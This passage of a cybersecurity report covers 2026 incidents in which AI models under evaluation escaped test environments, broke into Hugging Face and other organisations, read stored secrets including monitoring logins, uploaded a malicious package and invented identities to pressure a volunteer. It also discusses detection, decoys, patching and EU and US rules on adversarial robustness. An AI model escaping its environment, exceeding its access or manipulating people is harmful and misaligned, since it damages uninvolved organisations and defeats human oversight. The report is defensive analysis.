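Other intrusions in 2026 had no human attacker. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model got out of their test environment while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills (OpenAI, 2026). They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the models' actions, dated 9 to 13 July, and found that they had spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems.

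Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its monitoring uses a language model to sort security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a combination of signals revealed the attack. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the early probes were each too weak to trigger an escalation. If an attack is under way during one hour in 10,000, and a weak signal is five times as likely in that hour as in any other, one such signal raises the chance of an attack to only about 1 in 2,000, but five independent ones raise it to 24%.

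The company ended the intrusion by closing the flaw, rebuilding the affected machines and cancelling stolen logins. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The models had moved through its systems over a weekend, so slow alerts may have delayed its response.

OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, 12 days before the first recovered action in the Hugging Face attack. On-call staff decided the test could continue. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests used a recently disclosed flaw to take over a machine in the company's own network, then read 956 stored secrets, including logins belonging to the monitoring tool.

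Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations, starting in April, because a misconfiguration had left test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found all three cases within two days, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but an older model carried on after reaching the same conclusion. In another case, a public software registry's automatic checks removed a malicious package that Claude had uploaded, but this took about an hour, and 15 systems had already run the package by then.

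AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, but general network monitoring flagged suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. By then, an agent had invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public project, but the volunteer refused. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

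Hugging Face and AISI caught these intrusions by watching their own systems. More often, someone else noticed first, or nobody did for months. Neal Swaelens, head of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal wasn't discovered for months. Public cases probably make defenders look better than they are, because they exclude intrusions that nobody has detected.

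### Checks against a baseline

The cheapest assessment checks whether an organisation takes basic precautions. Cyber Essentials, a scheme backed by the UK government, covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user accounts and protection from malware. At the basic level, an assessor reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests.

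These checks would have addressed the weakness behind the FortiGate break-ins. The scheme requires a firewall's management page to be kept off the internet unless the business needs it there, and then the page must have extra protection, such as a second login step. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that automated attack programs still mostly look for easy openings of this kind, such as default passwords. It also cites a count of 10,848 online services running such programs, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

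A certificate from the scheme shows that the precautions were in place on the day of the assessment. The assessment doesn't test whether anyone would notice an intruder outside working hours, and the scheme recommends backups without requiring them. The NCSC directs operators of critical infrastructure to its more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework, which also covers detection and recovery.

### Staged attacks

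A staged attack tests people as well as equipment. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme and the European Union's TIBER-EU framework set out how to run one at a bank or another important financial firm. Specialists first study which real groups would want to attack the firm and how they work. A second team then imitates those groups against the firm's live systems, and only a few managers know it is a test. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together to find out what the defenders missed.

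Red teaming comes closest to measuring whether an organisation would detect and stop a particular attacker, but the result depends on which attacker the testers choose to imitate. The attack phase of a TIBER-EU test lasts about 12 weeks, which suits imitating a patient human group. A firm that does well in such a test could still be unable to respond to an attack within a few hours. It is unclear how many supervisors' exercises already assume an attacker that works at the speed of an AI agent.

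Testers could close that gap by using an AI agent as the attacker, but the incidents of July 2026 show the danger of running one on a live bank's systems. The agent might damage real records or enter the systems of a supplier that never agreed to the test. When AISI had agents attack its research platform, it gave them a separate copy. Using a copy removes most of the risk, but it usually also excludes the staff whose reactions the test should measure. A compromise is to run the agent on the copy, record how fast it moves, and have human testers reproduce that pace on the live network.

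### Searching the organisation's own code

Organisations can also use AI models to look for flaws before an attacker finds them. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in 2026 in which nine UK government organisations used frontier AI models to examine government code that was already public. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model use, about £32 each, excluding salaries. One flaw would have let an outsider run programs on the machine that builds a key government service, just by posting a comment. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

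The count overstates the number of new problems, because teams already knew about some of the findings and had other protections in place. The most successful teams gave the models narrow jobs in a longer process. One such process had six AI stages, each challenging the one before, and a person then checked every line. The Centre concluded that this structure mattered more than the choice of model, and that models flagged possible flaws much faster than people could check them.

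The method works on settings as well as code. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for mistakes in the institute's own cloud set-up. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two government pilots had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities by October 2026. None of these trials measured how many flaws the models missed, so an organisation can't treat a search that finds nothing as proof that its software is safe.

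A known flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it. In a speech on 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a central service that monitors government systems for weaknesses had helped to cut the time taken to fix them from 50 days to eight. Other changes may have contributed to this large improvement, and a single figure does not show whether a few repairs took much longer. A 15-hour attack could also finish well before an eight-day repair.

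### Rehearsing response and recovery

In the simplest rehearsal, managers sit round a table and talk through an invented attack. This reveals whether they know who is allowed to shut down a system. It would probably have been useful at OpenAI, where the people who received the alert of 27 June let the test continue. But to find out how long a shutdown takes and whether the backups work, staff have to disconnect real machines and restore real data, with someone timing them.

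Rehearsals should include the tools that responders plan to use. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. It advises choosing and testing such a model before an emergency. SANS warns that the records of an AI attack may contain large amounts of false evidence, such as the agent's ramblings and test code that looks like malware. Responders could practise on such records.

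Backups need particular care because attackers look for them. The FortiGate attacker targeted backup servers, which Amazon describes as a common preparation for ransomware, an attack that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in July 2026, and then a version aimed at companies' trained AI models. Such models are expensive to replace, and their owners may have no second copy. Organisations should therefore rehearse for an attacker who has an administrator's password and has already tried to delete the backups.

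### A 15-hour attack on one firm

Suppose the maker of a wholesaler's remote-access software publishes a fix for a serious flaw on a Monday, and by Wednesday attackers know how to exploit the flaw. They then try the firm at random times, on average once every ten days. If the firm takes 50 days to install the fix, it is exposed for 48 days, and the chance of at least one attack in that time is 1 − e^(−4.8), or 99%. If it takes eight days, it is exposed for six, and the chance is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. If it installs the fix within hours, it closes the flaw before attackers can exploit it.

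Patching doesn't stop an attacker with a stolen password, so suppose one gets in at 10 p.m. on a Friday. It needs 15 hours to take control of the network, about as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. The firm can restore two servers at a time, and each takes three hours.

| | The firm today | With someone on call and a practised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets in | Friday 22:00 | Friday 22:00 |
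| Software raises an alert | Saturday 02:00 | Saturday 02:00 |
| Someone reads the alert | Monday 08:00 | Saturday 02:15 |
| Staff finish isolating the affected machines | Monday 14:00 | Saturday 05:00 |
| Servers to restore | 40 | 4 |
| Last server restored | Thursday 02:00 | Saturday 11:00 |

The firm keeps control of its network if

time to detect + time to isolate < time the attacker needs.

Today the left side is 64 hours, so the attacker has full control for 49 hours before the staff cut it off. With the changes, the left side falls to seven hours. Both columns use the same monitoring software, which raises its alert at the same moment. Restoration is also much faster in the second column, even with the same backups, because the attacker has reached fewer machines. The Thursday finish optimistically assumes that the backups survived two days under the attacker's control.

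Seven hours would not be enough against GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took a little over five. The firm could let software isolate a machine automatically, though false alerts would cause some interruptions. It could also try to detect the attacker earlier with decoys, such as fake logins that no employee has any reason to use. If 5% of the logins an attacker finds are decoys and it tries 30 at random, it has a 79% chance of using at least one decoy. The NCSC recommended such decoys in November 2026, partly because they use up an agent's time. An agent that learned to recognise decoys would be less likely to use one, although SANS considers this difficult for agents at present.

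An average response time can hide slow responses outside working hours, and a test held on a Tuesday morning measures a firm when it is best able to respond. A firm that works from nine to five on weekdays is open for 40 of the week's 168 hours, so an attack that starts at a random time has a 76% chance of starting while the firm is closed.

### The December 2026 advice

The NCSC published new advice on 1 December 2026 alongside the Zero Energy results. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The NCSC's Peter Haigh acknowledged that the measures are not new, but said organisations now need them more urgently. The recent intrusions support some of these measures more directly than others.

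| Advice | Evidence from the intrusions |
|---|---|
| Take services off the internet unless they need to be there, and put others behind a login system or a private connection | Would have closed the FortiGate attacker's way in |
| Fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days | The FortiGate attacker failed against updated software, and agents entered OpenAI's network through a known flaw |
| Monitor continuously and respond quickly | Hugging Face caught its intruder, while two of the organisations that Claude entered noticed nothing |
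| Be able to isolate and recover systems while critical services keep running | Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines |
| Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor | None directly |
| Use passkeys or a second login step, protect administrators' accounts, and test backups | Weak passwords let intruders into FortiGate devices and some of the systems that Claude entered |

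(A passkey is a login secret that stays on the user's device, so there is no password to guess or reuse.)

Patching within hours is the most demanding item, since Cyber Essentials has long allowed 14 days for serious flaws. Patching also covers only part of the problem. The FortiGate attacker got in without using a flaw, and OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw that had no fix. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites the NCSC's annual report, which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote-access services. Patching does little against phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

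### The cost of haste

A hurried fix can cause an outage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update was meant to help detect attacks rather than repair a flaw, but an untested repair can fail in the same way.

Whether a hurried fix is worth the risk depends on the flaw. Suppose one hurried fix in 50 causes a six-hour outage, an average of 0.12 hours of lost service per fix. If a break-in would interrupt the wholesaler's service for 60 hours, hurrying reduces the expected loss whenever waiting would raise the chance of a break-in by more than 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500. Waiting a week could easily do that for a serious flaw in a system that faces the internet, but may not for a flaw in a machine that outsiders can't reach. Stolen data would strengthen the case for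 speed, whereas a hospital whose equipment depends on the system has more to lose from a six-hour outage.

Firms can reduce the risk of a fix breaking their systems by installing it on a few machines first, checking that they still work, and keeping a way to undo it. Even a two-hour trial leaves time to patch the same day. The NCSC earlier advised organisations to switch on automatic updates and otherwise to deal with the riskiest flaws first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. The NCSC also pointed out that old, unsupported products receive no fixes.

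### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Attackers are usually said to have the advantage because they need only one opening, while defenders have to protect everything. *Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 study, warns that AI could make this worse, because defenders may be unable to afford the best AI across all their systems while attackers can still afford to aim it at one part. Prices in 2026 weaken that argument for finding flaws, since the UK government's trial cost each organisation an average of about £1,400 in model use. They don't weaken it for repairing flaws, because repairs still need people.

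Models have also been better at breaking into systems than at detecting break-ins. The security company Simbian tested 11 models on finding multi-stage attacks in realistic records of network activity, and none passed, according to Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026). The study is from April 2026, before the Astra models, and tested models working with little assistance. Simbian also sells AI tools to security teams. At Hugging Face, a model sorted alerts within a larger system and people took over, so the company's success doesn't contradict Simbian's result.

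Safeguards on AI models can also put defenders at a disadvantage. Hugging Face's responders lost access to commercial models when they needed them, while the agents attacking them were running with reduced safeguards. Some programmes address this by giving trusted defenders fuller access, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme. A firm that applies only after an attack begins may not get an answer in time.

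Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own systems first, with full access to the code. How much this helps depends on whether a model misses flaws at random or misses the same ones every time. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and each search has an 80% chance of finding any given one. If the misses are random, one search followed by repairs leaves an average of four flaws, and an attacker who runs the same model once against four remaining flaws has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one. Three searches, each followed by repairs, leave an average of 0.16 flaws. If the model always misses the same flaws, repeating the search doesn't help, but attackers using that model can't find those flaws either, so the remaining danger is that a later model will.

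A defender should search for flaws more than once and repeat the search whenever a stronger model appears, ideally before attackers can download an equivalent. Open-weight models currently trail closed ones by a few months, so the defender has about that long. An organisation that takes 50 days to fix what it finds uses up much of that time. If it fixes only the critical flaws, later attackers can rediscover the others.

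Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes the long-term balance between attack and defence as uncertain, since AI may improve each by different amounts. For now, the evidence suggests that attackers have an advantage over organisations with exposed systems, weak passwords or nobody on call, because AI lets them try thousands of such targets with little effort. There is too little evidence to tell whether they have an advantage over well-run organisations. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* observes that the Hugging Face intruder used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy. Giving each program only the access it needs, with logins that soon expire, limits an intruder at any speed, even when no staff are awake to respond.

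## What do laws and standards require developers to show?

No developer can prove that an AI system withstands every attack, so regulators can instead ask which attacks the developer considered, how it tested for them, what the tests found and how it will respond when an attack succeeds. The European Union's AI Act makes much of this a legal duty, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Comparable commitments in the United States are voluntary.

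### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes a system as high-risk if it could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, for example by misreading medical scans or wrongly refusing credit. Article 15 requires such systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The article lists data poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidential data, and model poisoning (tampering with a ready-made component such as a downloaded model).

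The Act uses "robustness" differently from most engineers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the legal term covers accidental problems, such as a new X-ray machine that changes how images look. Resistance to deliberate attacks comes under cybersecurity, where the wording is slightly weaker. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks, perhaps because developers have less control over attackers than over their own products.

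What counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the law allows some remaining risk. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, such as a maximum attack success rate or a perturbation budget that a system must withstand.

Developers also choose their own accuracy metrics, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one metric than another. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour. An attack that hides every tumour lowers overall accuracy from 100% to 95%, but lowers the share of tumours found from 100% to zero.

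### General-purpose models

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, which ordinary chatbots and email assistants usually are not. The provider of the underlying model may have separate duties under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act, as adopted, presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but it sets no numerical standard for how well a model must resist attack.

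Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The testing is meant to uncover large-scale harms, so it may not cover a prompt injection that steals one person's emails.

Developers can rely on a code of practice that the European Commission has assessed as adequate to show that they comply. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, describes the legal effect of these codes as limited.

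### Dates and unfinished standards

The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine the developers of those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
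| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Companies should not count on another delay, because the dates are fixed and do not depend on whether the supporting standards are ready (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

The rules are more lenient for older systems. If a company first sells a medical classifier in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the design changes significantly, the full duties apply. This could discourage a company from retraining an old model to resist attacks, if the retraining counts as a significant change.

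Technical standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into criteria an engineer can check. Following them is voluntary, but once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers.

The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. The first to gain this status was EN 18286, a quality management standard that covers how a company organises its work. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The standards on cybersecurity, risk management and the evaluation of computer vision are still in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

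The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 (2026), covers attacks on AI systems. It has clauses on poisoning tests, adversarial tests, acceptance criteria and what the attacker is assumed to know. According to its introduction, it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a developer can use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation.

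The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which describes faint pixel changes better than stickers. A developer who tested only for small perturbations could miss attacks that are easier to carry out.

Public comments on the draft closed on 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body DIN. Any weaknesses that commenters found may remain in the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that skips the final vote if the first vote is positive and leaves the comments for the next version.

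### Assessing a medical image classifier

Under EU medical device law, a company generally needs approval from a notified body to sell diagnostic software, such as a program that looks for tumours in chest scans. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under the amended AI Act, the body's assessment must also cover the requirements of Article 15.

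1. The company compiles technical documentation. This describes the system's purpose, the origin of the training images, the cybersecurity measures, the test methods and the results, with signed and dated test reports. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.
2. It also documents its quality management, including how it handles data, tests changes and deals with incidents.
3. The notified body examines both sets of documents. Where relevant, it can get full access to the training and test data.
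4. If the evidence is insufficient, the notified body can ask for more tests or run its own. It can get access to the model's parameters only if other reasonable ways of checking have failed.
5. If the product passes, the company can put the CE mark on it and sell it across the EU. The notified body then audits the quality management system periodically.

The strongest attacks on image classifiers use the model's parameters. Because a notified body has limited access to those parameters, it will often have to rely on white-box tests that the company ran or paid for.

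No official list sets out which robustness tests a notified body must accept. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checks based on Article 15, including stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, and red teaming. For red teaming, the assessor examines whether adversarial testing takes place, which is easier to establish than whether the testing was done well.

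For this classifier, convincing evidence on poisoning would include records and hashes of the training images, along with tests for hidden triggers. Evidence on adversarial examples would include the results of an adaptive attack on the whole product, including the software that loads and resizes the scans. A mathematical certificate could support the case, but the Act doesn't require one.

The company would have to propose its own pass mark and defend it. Suppose it requires that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for that kind of attack is below 1%, with 95% confidence. If 50 attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%. But 300 failed attempts with a weak attack would meet the same target, so the notified body also has to judge the quality of the attack.

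Notified bodies may not all have the skills for this. Bodies that already assess medical devices can assess AI systems under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Act's designation codes include one for systems that process images and video but none for attacks on AI, so designation alone does not show that a body can run an adaptive attack.

Many other high-risk systems get less outside scrutiny. The developer of a recruitment or credit-scoring system normally assesses its own product, without a notified body. For some connected products, meeting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Medical devices cannot use this route because they fall outside that Act, according to an independent guide to it.

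The procedure for medical devices may change before 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the medical device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws.

### Guidance from NIST and ETSI

The 2025 taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST is voluntary. It describes the limits of widely used defences, which lack strong guarantees, but does not recommend how much risk to accept because this depends on the use. A company therefore cannot pass or fail it, though a hospital could use it to ask a supplier which attacks its system had been tested against.

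NIST's later work treats these attacks as part of ordinary security management. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and withstanding AI-enabled attacks. The profile helps organisations set priorities but does not certify that a model is robust.

ETSI, another European standards organisation, sets baseline requirements in EN 304 223. According to *Auto-ART*, the standard has 13 security principles covering five phases of an AI system's life. These give developers a more direct checklist than NIST's taxonomy. But the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act, so following ETSI's standard does not bring the same presumption of compliance.

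### Outside audits in the United States

The leaders of six AI companies agreed to outside audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

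A meeting on 3 December with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX set the first deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee review compliance by then.

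The auditors may therefore start work a month before minimum standards exist. The reported terms include no pass mark and no duty to publish the findings. They also focus on dangerous capabilities and on models that enter other systems unexpectedly, whereas Article 15 is about attacks on the AI system itself. A European notified body can keep a product off the market by refusing to certify it, but an auditor's criticism under the accord has no such legal effect.

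### Sound process or a misleading seal?

Nolte and colleagues argue that the law cannot demand full resistance because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to each defence. A fixed pass mark, such as 70% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, would not protect a model against stickers on road signs, and developers would train their models for that particular test. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) instead calls for robustness standards that take account of context. A duty tied to the state of the art can also become stricter as attacks improve, without a new law.

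Critics worry that such a duty leaves too much to the developer. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) points out that, without technical requirements, developers have to decide for themselves what is "suitable" or "appropriate" and justify it. When Nasr and colleagues re-tested published language-model defences, adaptive attacks broke many of them. An assessor who had trusted the original papers would have approved those defences.

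The order in which the standards are arriving makes this worse, because a company can already gain a presumption of compliance for its quality management while the standard for testing against attacks is unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the quality standard as a framework for "demonstrating conformity", and a customer may not realise that meeting it shows little about resistance to attack. The European Ombudsman has also looked into a complaint about how open the standards process is and how varied its experts are.

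Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite criticism, that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and the amendment only delayed the problem. Compulsory attack tests would add to that burden, mainly through the cost of skilled human testers, since automated attacks are now cheap.

The case for regulating process is strong when the rules also specify who does the testing and how hard the testers must try. The EU could do this without setting a numerical threshold by requiring an independent adaptive attack and publication of its threat model, date and results. Buyers could then see what a product had withstood. If developers can choose both the attack and the pass mark, the critics are right that a weak system can carry the CE mark.
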